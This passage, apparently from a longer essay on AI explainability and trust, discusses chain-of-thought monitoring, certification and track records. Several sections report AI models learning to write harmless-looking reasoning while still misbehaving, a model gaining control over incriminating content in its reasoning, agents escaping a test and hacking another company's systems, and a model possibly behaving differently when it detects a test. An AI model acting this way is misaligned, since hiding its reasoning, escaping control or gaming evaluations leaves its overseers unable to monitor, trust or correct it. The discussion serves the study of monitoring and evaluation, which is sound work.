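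The paper gives two reasons to expect misbehaviour to show in a model's written reasoning. First, models often write down their reasoning even when they don't have to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a training task. Second, models have to write out some of their reasoning on hard enough tasks. A standard language model can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next piece of text, so to go further it has to use the text as working memory. The paper cautions that some harmful actions may need little reasoning, and that a model might write down only the innocent part of its reasoning.

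A monitor can improve safety even if the reasoning it reads is incomplete. Suppose a language model carries out 10,000 tasks for the bank and does something harmful in 50 of them. The monitor flags 130 tasks, including 30 of the harmful ones, and staff stop those 30. The 9,870 tasks it doesn't flag still include 20 harmful ones, so a task whose reasoning looks innocent has a 0.2% chance of being harmful, compared with 0.5% for all tasks.

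Barez and colleagues could accept all of this, since their complaint is about treating a chain of thought as sufficient by itself. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both their paper and the monitorability paper.

### Training the reasoning to look good

A company has ordinary reasons to tidy up its model's reasoning. Customers may prefer it short and polite, and rambling or offensive passages could embarrass the company. The company could reward better-looking chains of thought during training, which would change what the model writes without necessarily changing what it does.

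Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which the reward depended partly on a monitor's verdict on the models' reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning but kept misbehaving. If this happened at the bank, the monitor might flag 60 tasks instead of 130, and staff might stop only 5 of the 50 harmful actions instead of 30. The bank might conclude from the drop in warnings that the model had become safer.

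The pressure can also be indirect. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same model writes the reasoning and the answer, so training it to give answers people like may also change its written reasoning. The reasoning could also change if human raters see it and score the answer lower because they dislike the reasoning.

Reasoning that is left alone can become harder to read. If developers reward a model only for right answers, nothing in the reward encourages plain English, and earlier research found that language models trained this way can drift away from it. A monitor needs text that is both readable and revealing, so *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores both legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether it includes what a reader would need to reach the same answer. A tidy argument about income and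 debts could score well on both even if the branch manager's remark had decided the case, so these scores can't replace the hint test.

Korbak and colleagues also do not rule out training the reasoning directly. Rewarding sound steps might make a model safer, and they accept that the gain in safety could sometimes justify a small loss of monitorability.

OpenAI's policy is to keep chains of thought away from graders, the language models that score a model's work during training. But according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders had access to the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and Anthropic has made the same mistake. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability as a result but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis.

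Monitorability has since fallen in OpenAI's newest released model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. Gizmodo quotes the model's safety documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models. OpenAI stresses that its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. A model can therefore behave better in tests while its reasoning becomes weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

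Changes in model design could also reduce the need for models to write their reasoning down. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the network several times and so can do more computation before producing any text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because they feared other companies would extend the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

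### One text for users and another for overseers

A developer could reduce the conflict by training only the final answer to be clear and polite, and leaving the chain of thought untouched for monitors and auditors. The applicant would get a readable letter, and the bank's auditor would get the model's unedited reasoning.

The applicant would lose information she might need. In more than half of the cases in the 2026 study of hints, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. Her letter could cite her income and debts while the branch manager's remark appeared only in a text she never saw. She could correct a wrong income figure, but she wouldn't know to object to the remark.

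Outsiders would no longer see the overseers' text. If only the bank and its supplier see the reasoning, nobody else can notice that it contradicts the letters, and both companies have a commercial interest in not finding out. Publishing the reasoning would let users report problems, but Korbak and colleagues warn that it could also pressure developers to train the reasoning to look safe, which would make it less useful to a monitor. They don't recommend for or against publication. A bank could instead show the reasoning to an independent auditor, who doesn't need it to look good.

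The auditor could also compare the two texts and flag every letter that leaves out something the reasoning mentions. In the study of hints, this would have caught the 55.4% of cases where only the reasoning mentioned the hint, but not the 11.8% where neither text did. The bank would then have to correct the flagged letters. If its supplier trained the model to avoid such mismatches, the model might learn either to include the manager's remark in the letter or to leave it out of both texts.

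## Does safety underpin trust?

An applicant who sees only the bank's letter, and not the reasoning the model wrote before it, has to trust someone. The bank could try to win her trust with a friendlier letter. Several philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists would have it start by making the system deserve her trust, and then give her evidence that it does. Put together, their views support an argument in five steps:

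1. The trust worth having is warranted trust. Someone who trusts a system that doesn't deserve it runs a risk without knowing it.
2. Trust in a system is warranted only if the system works properly and the person has good reason to think so.
3. A system that does unacceptable harm does not work properly.
4. So a system has to be safe before anyone's trust in it can be warranted.
5. An explanation matters because it can give people evidence that a system is safe, or that it isn't.

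The first four steps make safety necessary for warranted trust, but not sufficient. The fifth follows less strictly, because step 2 calls for evidence, and an explanation is only one kind, alongside test results and accident records. The steps also allow explanations to be useful in other ways, such as showing a refused applicant which figure to correct.

Ride-hailing apps, for example, show customers a live map of where their driver is. The map was reassuring when it was new, but customers keep using the apps because cars arrive on time and get them home safely. A better map would do little to help a company whose drivers kept crashing.

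### What makes a system trustworthy

The second step comes from Kästner and colleagues. On their definition, a system is trustworthy to a particular person in a particular context if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- (a) The system works properly in that context.
- (b) If the person came to believe that it works properly, she would be justified in believing so.

Condition (b) concerns the person's evidence, so the same system can be trustworthy to one person and not to another. In their example, a new system for detecting cancer may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail, but not to his friend, an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works. If someone gave her good evidence, the system could become trustworthy to her without any change to its code.

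Kästner and colleagues think accurate explanations can help provide this evidence. They call this a theoretical point about what would justify a belief, so experiments in which explanations failed to raise trust don't refute it. The experiments on faulty advice are a bigger problem for their claim, because if clinicians who see an explanation are hardly better at rejecting a biased model's diagnoses, it is doubtful that the explanation gave them much reason to believe the model works.

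People can trust a system that is untrustworthy or distrust one that is trustworthy. Kästner and colleagues imagine a judge who greatly trusts a racist system for assessing defendants. An explanation that increased the judge's trust would make matters worse, while one that exposed the racism would help by destroying that trust. They also imagine an elderly person who distrusts a navigation system despite knowing that it is reliable. That system needs no repair, and the distrust mostly just slows that person's journey, whereas the judge's misplaced trust harms the defendants.

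Ideally a system would be both trustworthy and trusted, but Kästner and colleagues give three reasons for working on trustworthiness first:

- **Practical:** Designers have much more control over how well a system works than over what people feel about it, which also depends on advertising, past experience and the opinions of friends.
- **Moral:** An untrustworthy system will either lose people's trust in the long run or keep it by mistake, and the mistake can be devastating. A trustworthy system will often do less harm even if nobody trusts it.
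- **Sustainability:** People who were persuaded to trust a bad system will probably stop when it fails them, whereas a good system can gain trust as people use it.

The sustainability reason is a prediction, and the research on algorithm aversion supports only half of it, since people can lose trust even in a good algorithm after it makes a few mistakes.

### From public life to algorithms

The philosopher Onora O'Neill had already argued for putting trustworthiness first, with doctors, politicians and shopkeepers in mind. In her talk *What we don't understand about trust*, she calls "more trust" a stupid aim. The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted him too much. She would aim for more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy, which means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular respect. She might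 trust a schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus.

O'Neill also objects to the idea of rebuilding trust, because trust is something other people give. All an organisation can do is be trustworthy and provide usable evidence of it. Her example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. This makes the shop vulnerable to its customers, which is good evidence that it is confident in the socks' quality. An AI supplier could do something similar by agreeing to pay for any harm its model causes, even if nobody could explain the model's outputs.

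She warns that formal systems of accountability can backfire. A midwife told her that the paperwork now took longer than delivering the baby. Likewise, if a hospital made doctors file an explanation for every AI recommendation, the filing could take up time they needed to check the recommendations.

The statistician David Spiegelhalter's *Should We Trust Algorithms?* (2020) applies O'Neill's ideas to AI and distinguishes claims made by an algorithm from claims made about it. The bank's model makes the first kind when it gives an applicant a 31% risk of default, and the supplier makes the second when it says the model would have cut losses by 12%. Explaining the 31% doesn't show that the 12% is correct, so a manager who wants to know whether the model works needs separate evidence.

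Spiegelhalter would gather that evidence in four phases, modelled on drug testing. His 2018 talk *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* sets them out:

| Phase | For a drug | For an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First safety tests on people | Performance on test cases |
| 2 | Estimates of the effect and best use in selected patients | Comparison with human experts, and tests with users |
| 3 | Randomised trials against existing treatment | Controlled trials of the algorithm's effect in real use |
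| 4 | Watching for long-term side effects | Monitoring for problems in routine use |

A trial he describes in the talk shows why the third phase matters. Over 29 months, researchers randomly assigned 40 junior doctors in an emergency department to work as usual, to fill in forms that asked for an initial diagnosis, or to use the forms along with a diagnostic program, with or without feedback on their performance. The doctors treated more than 5,000 patients with acute abdominal pain.

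The program was clumsy and only 64% accurate. When it diagnosed appendicitis, it was wrong more often than right. Doctors used it in about half of cases, and it hardly ever corrected a mistaken diagnosis. But among patients whose pain had no specific cause, admissions and operations fell by more than 45%. Spiegelhalter thinks the forms and the computer encouraged junior doctors to commit to a diagnosis, and they became better at recognising harmless pain. Neither the program's accuracy nor the doctors' trust in it would have predicted this benefit.

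### Trust in a stated promise

Kästner and colleagues leave "works properly" deliberately vague. Jacovi and colleagues (2020) offer a way to make it specific in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They say a person trusts an AI system when that person believes it will keep a particular contract and accepts the risk that it won't. The contract is a commitment about how the system will behave in a given context, and they insist that it be explicit. For the bank's model, one contract might be to refuse creditworthy women no more often than creditworthy men. A supplier that claims only that its model is "trustworthy" hasn't specified what people can rely on it to do.

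On this account, trust is warranted only if the system's ability to keep the contract causes it. Jacovi and Miller give the example of a user who trusts a model because its interface looks professional. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the model may never fail her. Her trust is still unwarranted, because she would trust the model just as much if its predictions got worse.

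Researchers can test this by measuring people's trust, changing how well the model works, and measuring trust again. Suppose doctors rate their trust in a diagnostic system at 4 out of 5, and the researchers then replace the model with a much worse one. If the rating falls to 2 after the doctors have used the new version, most of their trust depended on the model's quality. If it falls only to 3.9, nearly all of their trust came from something else.

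The two accounts differ on whether a safe system is trustworthy if nobody can check it. Jacovi and Miller would say it is, since they require only that the system can keep its contract, while Kästner and colleagues would say it isn't, because nobody would be justified in believing that it works. The stricter definition is more useful to an applicant deciding whether to rely on the system, since she can't act on a fact she has no evidence for.

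*Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* (Natarajan, Binns and colleagues, 2023) argues that explanations are one source of evidence, but that they too need contracts specifying what they can be trusted to do. A method that tells an applicant what to change to get a loan is not designed to reveal faults in the model, and nobody should trust it to. Natarajan and colleagues complain that the papers introducing SHAP and counterfactual explanations never specified what each method was good for. A developer who offers SHAP values as evidence of safety is therefore relying on the method to do something its inventors did not promise it would do.

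Step 5 is too narrow in describing explanations only as evidence, because an explanation can also make a model usable for a limited purpose. Jacovi and Miller describe a model that is right only half the time, no better than guessing, but whose mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose the bank's model is right about 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, and the two groups are the same size. A loan officer who doesn't know this can't make use of the model. If an explanation reveals the pattern, she can follow the model for salaried applicants and assess the others herself.

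### Does trust follow safety in practice?

The argument is a normative one about what trust should depend on. The causal claim that people do trust safe systems more than unsafe ones could be false even if the argument is sound. For example, Duenser and Douglas point out that people may trust or distrust the developers instead of the system.

In experiments, people's trust in a system depended partly on how well it performed, when they could see its performance. They trusted an accurate classifier of offensive tweets more than one that was nearly always wrong. But people also trusted a nutrition app that had no algorithm behind it.

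Other technologies give reason to doubt the causal claim. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* reports that the share of Americans who believed genetically modified foods were safe fell to 37% by 2014 and 27% by 2020, although about 88% of surveyed scientists considered them safe. The share who thought vaccination extremely important fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024. The article attributes the decline in vaccine confidence mainly to falling trust in institutions, not to new scientific evidence. These figures measure beliefs about safety and importance rather than trust, but they suggest that public confidence can fall sharply without a matching fall in safety.

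Events in 2026 allow another test of whether public trust follows safety, or at least news about safety. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, a researcher at Anthropic resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and major AI companies called for slower development. If trust follows safety or news about it, it should have fallen.

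Trust in AI was already low, and opinion of it was getting worse, before the incidents began. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that only 21% of Americans trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that this figure had barely changed since April 2025, despite the article's headline. Over the same period, the share who used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

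The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of 1,277 adults in a later Reuters/Ipsos poll, taken in September, thought AI was having a negative impact on society. This was up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the question was introduced in March. A three-point difference could easily be due to chance in samples of this size, and the August poll also came after the July hack. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% of voters in an October Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025.

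The measured change was small or absent, and inattention is unlikely to be the main reason, since 69% of the people in the September poll had followed the news about calls for a slowdown. But the polls asked about harm and danger, and neither asked whether people trusted a particular system, so they neither confirm nor refute the causal claim. O'Neill thinks polls are a poor guide to trust in any case. Someone who is asked "Do you trust fishmongers?" would sensibly reply, "To do what?" A person can fear that AI agents will escape their developers' control and still reasonably trust a chatbot to correct her spelling.

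### A safe system can still serve someone else

A system can pose little danger and still not deserve trust. A shopping assistant might never recommend a hazardous product but always recommend the one that earns its owner the most. In the March poll, only 5% of Americans thought that organisations representing their interests were leading the development of AI. Safety tests would not change the minds of people who object to whose interests AI serves.

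Defenders of the argument can broaden what "works properly" means. Kästner and colleagues do this, writing that a hiring system has to be just and fair to count as working properly, even if nobody made fairness a requirement. The broader meaning deals with the case of the shopping assistant. But if safety includes fairness, honesty and loyalty to the user, the claim that safety underpins trust means little more than that people should trust good systems.

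It is better to define safety narrowly and accept that it is only one requirement for trust. Jacovi and Miller suggest drawing contracts from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which list seven key requirements. One is technical robustness and safety, and the others include privacy, fairness and accountability. A person deciding whether to trust the shopping assistant would then need evidence on several points. The objection refutes the view that safety is the whole foundation of trust, but it doesn't refute the first four steps, which claim only that safety is necessary.

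### People judge safety by signs

A patient can't see whether a diagnostic system is safe. Even if it diagnoses her correctly, she doesn't know whether it is reliable or was right by chance. She has to rely on signs such as a doctor's recommendation, a certificate or a convincing explanation, and an unsafe system can have some of these too. Telling people to base their trust on safety may therefore seem unrealistic.

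The definition of Kästner and colleagues allows for this, since condition (b) requires evidence, not direct observation. A sign is good evidence of safety if it would probably be missing from an unsafe system. Suppose 80 of 100 medical systems on sale are safe, and an independent laboratory passes 76 of the safe systems and 2 of the 20 unsafe ones. A buyer who chooses among those that passed has a 97% chance of getting a safe one (76 out of 78). Now suppose that 76 of the safe systems and 19 of the unsafe ones come with a fluent explanation. A buyer who chooses among those has an 80% chance (76 out of 95), the same as if she had chosen at random from all 100.

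The laboratory's certificate helps only people who trust the laboratory. Jacovi and Miller accept that laypeople can base their trust in a system on an expert's opinion, but laypeople then have to judge the expert. *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the sources of that distrust in computer science and law, warns that external review won't promote trust if people distrust the reviewers. It adds that disclosure can feed misunderstandings when people are already suspicious. The Open Knowledge Foundation therefore wants people to withhold trust from public algorithms by default and instead trust regulation, practices and organisations built to deserve it.

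This moves the problem from the system to the institutions that vouch for it, which is still progress. A patient who can't test a neural network can still find out who paid the laboratory and whether it has ever failed a product. Americans seem to want signs of this kind, since a vast majority favour making AI companies meet independent safety benchmarks, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

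### When distrust makes a system less safe

A warning doesn't protect patients if staff ignore it. Suppose one alarm detects 90 of every 100 emergencies on a ward, but nurses distrust it and respond to only 20% of its correct warnings, so they reach 18 patients in time. A second alarm detects only 60, but nurses trust it and respond to 90% of its correct warnings, so they reach 54. In this case, the ward is safer with the second alarm because nurses trust it more.

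This example is compatible with the argument. Even if nurses responded to every warning, the worse alarm would help only 60 patients, while the better one would help 90. Trust determines how much of a system's benefit people receive, but the system's quality limits how much benefit is possible. Distrust of alarms is also often deserved, and the Sepsis Watch team at Duke's hospital responded with a better model and nurses to screen the warnings, as well as efforts to win staff over.

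However, people can distrust a good system even when it has no serious fault. Spiegelhalter's 2018 talk discusses calculators that tell people their "heart age", which is the age of a healthy person with the same risk of disease. In a trial with more than 3,000 people, those who learned their heart age had reduced their risk more after 12 months than those who got an ordinary risk score. But some of the 2.9 million people who used a version his team had helped adapt were furious. The calculator told nearly everyone that their heart was older than they were, and it ignored exercise because family doctors' records did not include it.

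Efforts to build trust in a system like this are reasonable, but evidence that the system works should come first. O'Neill also thinks trust is necessary. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, her 2002 lectures, opens with Confucius's advice that a ruler who can't keep all of weapons, food and trust should give up weapons first, then food, and keep trust to the end.

Distrust can also protect people, because it makes them watchful. If a hospital persuaded its nurses to trust an alarm completely, the people most likely to notice when it started to fail would no longer be watching for problems.

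### When explanation runs out

Some people argue that we will have to trust AI whether or not anyone can explain it. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) supports this view with a mathematical model that treats explaining as a search. The explainer must search a network of concepts for one that the listener also knows, then build a path from it to whatever needs explaining. Everyone in the model is honest, motivated and able to communicate perfectly.

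If the explainer knows *N* concepts and shares *K* of them with the listener, the expected number of attempts before finding a shared one is:

*N* / (*K* + 1)

If the explainer knows 300 concepts and shares 10 of them with the listener, it needs about 27 attempts. If it knows 600 and still shares only 10, it needs about 55. Greater expertise therefore makes a system harder to explain unless its common ground with the listener also grows.

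Each attempt also takes time, so people may sensibly give up. Suppose understanding an output is worth ten minutes of a doctor's time, each attempt takes four, and she starts with no idea how much common ground she has with the system. In the model, the first attempt has a one in two chance of success, so it is worth five minutes on average and she should make it. If it fails, she has reason to think they have less in common. The next attempt has about a one in three chance and is worth only 3.3 minutes, so she should stop, even though a later attempt might have worked. She must then reject the output or take it on trust.

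The model understates the difficulty of explaining in some ways, since it assumes that any shared concept will do and that the listener accepts any chain of reasoning, however long. But it is too pessimistic in having the explainer try concepts blindly, because a real explainer can ask the doctor what she already knows, and she can ask questions in return. The model shows that explaining can take more effort than it is worth, but it doesn't show that trust is inevitable.

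But people depend on things they can't check. Without trust we would know very little and achieve few of our goals, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. A doctor who needs to trust something still needs a way to choose which system to trust. Truong and colleagues worry that language models will win trust with plausible but false explanations, and that people will then stop asking for real ones. They recommend independent verification and track records instead, pointing out that people trust calculators because calculators keep giving the right answer.

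Their solution is therefore close to the argument that safety comes first. When nobody can explain a system well enough, people need other evidence that it works. Truong and colleagues expect this to favour specialised systems, because a model that only assesses loans can build up a track record at that task. A chatbot may have answered millions of questions correctly and still have no track record on the question a doctor is about to ask.

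## If a system is shown to be safe, is an explanation still needed?

A good track record can justify relying on a system that nobody can explain. Several philosophers and legal scholars conclude that doctors and regulators should ask for better evidence of performance instead of explanations. Their argument concerns safety and trust, so it doesn't cover people who want an explanation for another purpose, such as contesting a refused loan.

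### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London thinks hospitals should choose algorithms by their measured results, since choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain exposes patients to avoidable mistakes. In 2019 he compared opaque models with medicines. Buijsman, who reviews London's argument and several like it, quotes his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London also warns that a convincing theory can do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would keep the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed it was false.

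In a 2021 article in *Science*, Boris Babic and colleagues applied similar reasoning to regulation. They argued that a post-hoc explanation may not reflect how a medical model actually reached its output, and so may give doctors a false sense of understanding. They urged regulators to test safety and effectiveness, if necessary in clinical trials, instead of requiring explanations.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, draw on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Someone who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing it is there, because eyesight is usually right about such things, even if she knows nothing about the retina. In the same way, a doctor can be justified in believing a reliable model's diagnosis. They add that explanations wouldn't remove the opacity. If a second program draws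 a heatmap to show how the first one reached its diagnosis, the doctor needs a reason to believe the heatmap. If a third program explained the second, the doctor would need a reason to believe that explanation too.

Durán and Jongsma say that even when a model is reliable and doctors are justified in believing its results, they still have to deliberate about what to do. A model may reliably predict that chemotherapy would give a patient two more months, and she may still not want it. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma note that several critics worried about whether the account can replace transparency and about its claim that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for trust.

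Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, tries to prove that interpretability is unnecessary. He ranks people by their access to a model. At level 0 they don't know it exists, at level 1 they can run it only in a limited way, at level 2 they can run it whenever they like on any data, and at level 3 they can also understand its inner workings. Like Jacovi and Miller, Shen takes trust to concern a particular contract about how the model will behave. Someone with level 2 access can measure whether the model meets that contract, so she doesn't need level 3.

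Shen also argues that understanding the inner workings is not enough. A programmer can trust a short program after reading it, but she has to run a long one to find out what it does. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users about bugs in some code because he had only proved it correct, not tried it.

The proof is short because it assumes that people can run the model as often as they need on the right data. Shen concedes that this can take enormous effort in practice. A patient can't run these tests herself, so she depends on someone else to run them and report the results honestly.

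### Reasons for decisions

Buijsman thinks the comparison with medicines fails because a diagnostic model, unlike a drug, takes part in the decision, and people expect reasons for decisions. A doctor who can't say how lithium works can still say that she prescribes it because it helped patients with similar symptoms in trials. But that reason is the drug's track record, and she could give the same kind of reason for following an opaque model. Buijsman accepts that people may value a doctor's reliability more than her ability to explain herself.

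His answer to Durán and Jongsma is stronger. The regress stops if people can check an explanation without needing another one. For example, if a loan applicant receives the counterfactual explanation that an income of $3,000 would have reversed the decision, the bank can enter $3,000 and check whether the decision changes.

Buijsman also reviews the philosopher Scott Robbins's argument that explanation is a catch-22. Robbins says that an explanation helps only people who know which reasons are acceptable, and that those people could write the acceptable reasons into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. Buijsman replies that people can often recognise good reasons without being able to write them down as rules. For example, most of us can tell whether someone is driving well, and for the right reasons, but it has been hard to write a program that drives.

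Buijsman's main reply is that a doctor can't judge from a model's overall accuracy whether to believe its output for a particular patient, since a model that is right 95% of the time can still do badly on unusual patients. The philosopher Maya Krishnan has pointed out that other software can handle many of the tasks people want explanations for. For unusual patients, an outlier detector can flag a case that differs from the training data without explaining anything. Buijsman objects that the detector can't show whether the model handled the unusual case sensibly. Suppose a model trained on adults' chest X-rays diagnoses pneumonia in a child. If an explanation shows that the diagnosis depended on a cloudy patch in the lung, the doctor has some reason to take it seriously. She should ignore the diagnosis if it depended on the size of the ribcage.

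This would be a good reason to want explanations if doctors used them that way. Buijsman suspects that it is partly an empirical question whether people spot more mistakes when they understand an output. In the experiments, explanations barely helped clinicians reject the advice of biased models. An engineer with a week to study the child's X-ray may do better than a doctor with two minutes.

### How many tests are enough?

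Suppose a hospital tries a model on *n* patients and it makes no dangerous mistake. The true rate of dangerous mistakes, *p*, could still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no mistake in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table shows how many cases a hospital would need to support different claims, and how long collecting them would take with 50 suitable patients a day.

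| Claim about dangerous mistakes | Cases needed without one | Time at 50 patients a day |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 months |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 20 months |
| At most 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 16 years |

If the model made one dangerous mistake during the trial, the bound would rise to about 4.7/*n*, and the last row would require about 470,000 cases.

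Testing works well for common failures. A hospital that wants to know whether a model misses 5% or 10% of pneumonias can find out by testing it on about a thousand patients who have the disease, and an explanation would add little. Tests are much less informative about rare disasters. Drug trials have the same limit, since 3,000 patients without a case of liver failure show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Regulators approve drugs on such evidence and keep watching for side effects afterwards, and London or Babic could reasonably ask for AI to be treated the same way.

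In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how much test driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are no deadlier than American traffic, which killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same for injuries would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury, which the same fleet could drive in about two months. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before release. They recommended adding methods such as simulation, but did not recommend explanations.

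The 3/*n* rule also assumes that future cases come from the same population as the tested ones. Shen describes early medical models that did well on one hospital's data, which people wrongly took to mean that they would do well at another. Even within one hospital, the bound is much weaker for a small group than for all patients. If 2% of the patients are pregnant, 300,000 cases include only 6,000 pregnant women, and the bound for them is 1 in 2,000. Testers must also be able to recognise a failure, and accuracy tests could not show them that the pneumonia model was wrong to rate asthma patients as low-risk.

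An explanation can suggest what to test, though it can't turn 3,000 tests into evidence for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Shen's example is an image classifier that recognises chocolate sauce partly by the spoon in the picture. A developer who suspects this can confirm it with a few pictures of spoons without sauce, whereas random testing might take thousands of pictures to reveal the pattern. Shen thinks interpretability is especially useful for finding such limitations, but he doesn't think it can show that a model will perform well, even if dozens of explanations suggest that the model has learned the right things.

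### When the tested system is not the one in use

Shen treats an AI system as a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input, and an update replaces it with another. If the supplier updates the model every month, the hospital collects only about 1,500 cases on each version, enough to support a claim of 1 in 500.

After an update, the supplier can recover some of the lost evidence by running the new version on all the old cases, which may take only hours. It can't redo a clinical trial this way, because doctors and patients might respond differently to the new version. To apply the trial's results to the new version, the supplier needs a reason to think the update didn't change the relevant behaviour. An explanation of what changed inside the model could provide one.

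A bigger problem arises if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done. Such a model can still be a fixed function in Shen's sense. Its outputs differ because the test inputs contain clues that real inputs lack. 300,000 tests without a failure would then not be a sample of real use, so they would give no bound on the failure rate there.

Better testing can sometimes solve this problem without any explanation. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the higher emissions by measuring them on the road, not by reading the software. AI developers can likewise make their tests harder to distinguish from real use. But if they fear that a model will seriously attack other people's computers, they can't wait for that to happen in real use. Looking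 inside the model for signs that it recognises tests is then one of the few ways to find out how far the test results can be trusted.

### Certification instead of explanation

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose verification and certification in place of post-hoc explanations for users. They accept that a system that was right in every situation would need no explanation, and consider what to do about opaque models that are sometimes wrong.

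Its diagnosis lists four symptoms and nine underlying causes. The symptoms are that explanations don't reliably give people the right amount of trust, that they help developers more than the users for whom DARPA intended them, that they can backfire, and that they do least for people with little technical knowledge. The causes include confusing a fact about the model with a fact about the world. For instance, an explanation might show that age mattered to a loan model. If the model used age to correct for its effects on other inputs, and age itself did not predict default, a bank would be wrong to conclude from the explanation that it did.

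Afroogh and colleagues also argue formally that explainable AI contradicts itself. Suppose a simpler model explains an opaque one. If the simpler model is complete and faithful, the opaque model is no longer opaque and explainable AI is unnecessary. If it isn't, someone needs a third model to explain how the first two are related, and so on without end.

The second half of this dilemma is weak for the same reason as Durán and Jongsma's regress argument. A street map leaves out most of a city, but a visitor can check it by walking down a street, without needing a second map. The first half depends largely on how Afroogh and colleagues define their terms. They restrict "explainable AI" to post-hoc explanations aimed mainly at users' trust, and they count a faithful explanation as evidence that the model was interpretable.

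Some of the experimental evidence against explanations is also weaker than it looks. The paper cites the study of clinicians and biased models, but the clinicians' accuracy fell at least as much without explanations, so the study doesn't show that explanations made matters worse. A more serious problem for Buijsman's main reply is that explanations tend to be less accurate near a model's decision boundary, where a small change in the input would reverse the output. Doctors often want help most in these cases.

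Afroogh and colleagues propose certification instead of explanations. Experts in each field would help build AI systems, test them under standard protocols and certify their performance. Review panels would set the criteria for each field, and records would show how accurate the system's predictions had been in different settings. A patient would rely on the certified system because she trusts her doctor, much as she takes a prescription without knowing how the drug works. For AI agents that choose their own tools and pass work to one another, Afroogh and colleagues recommend tamper-resistant logs and rules that software enforces while the agents run. They doubt that a later explanation could reconstruct what such agents did.

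Afroogh and colleagues still see interpretability as a tool for developers. They accept that explanation methods are useful for debugging, detecting harmful requests to language models and steering models' behavior. They prefer simple, understandable models where these perform well enough, and they want research on the inner workings of opaque models to continue. This is close to Biecek and Samek's RED explanations, although Afroogh and colleagues would rather not call the results explanations.

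Their own medical example shows why this research matters for safety. They point out that people have used acetaminophen for decades although scientists don't fully understand how it relieves pain. But in the 1970s, researchers worked out how an overdose damages the liver, which led to the antidote doctors still use. Trials could show that the drug was safe at normal doses, but treating an overdose required some knowledge of how it harms the liver.

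The proposal combines expert certification before release with expert checks of outputs during use. For certification, the 3/*n* rule limits what experts can claim about rare failures. To check outputs, they need time and some way to recognise a mistake. Checking 1,000 scans a day at five minutes each would take 83 hours of expert work. A radiologist who checks a diagnosis must either repeat it, which loses much of the benefit of the system, or look at what it was based on, which requires an explanation. Afroogh and colleagues report no experiment comparing certification with explanation. They acknowledge that relying on experts could create bottlenecks and introduce the experts' biases, and that powerful interests could capture the process.

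### Explanation according to role and risk

*Explainability Is Not a Feature*, a position paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, starts from similar complaints but reaches a milder conclusion. Researchers still disagree about what an explanation is and whom it is for. The paper attributes this to treating explainability as a technical property that a model has or lacks. It argues that whether an explanation is needed depends on people's roles, the decision they face and the risk involved. Since indiscriminate or exhaustive explanations can undermine trust, it recommends explaining selectively and for a stated purpose.

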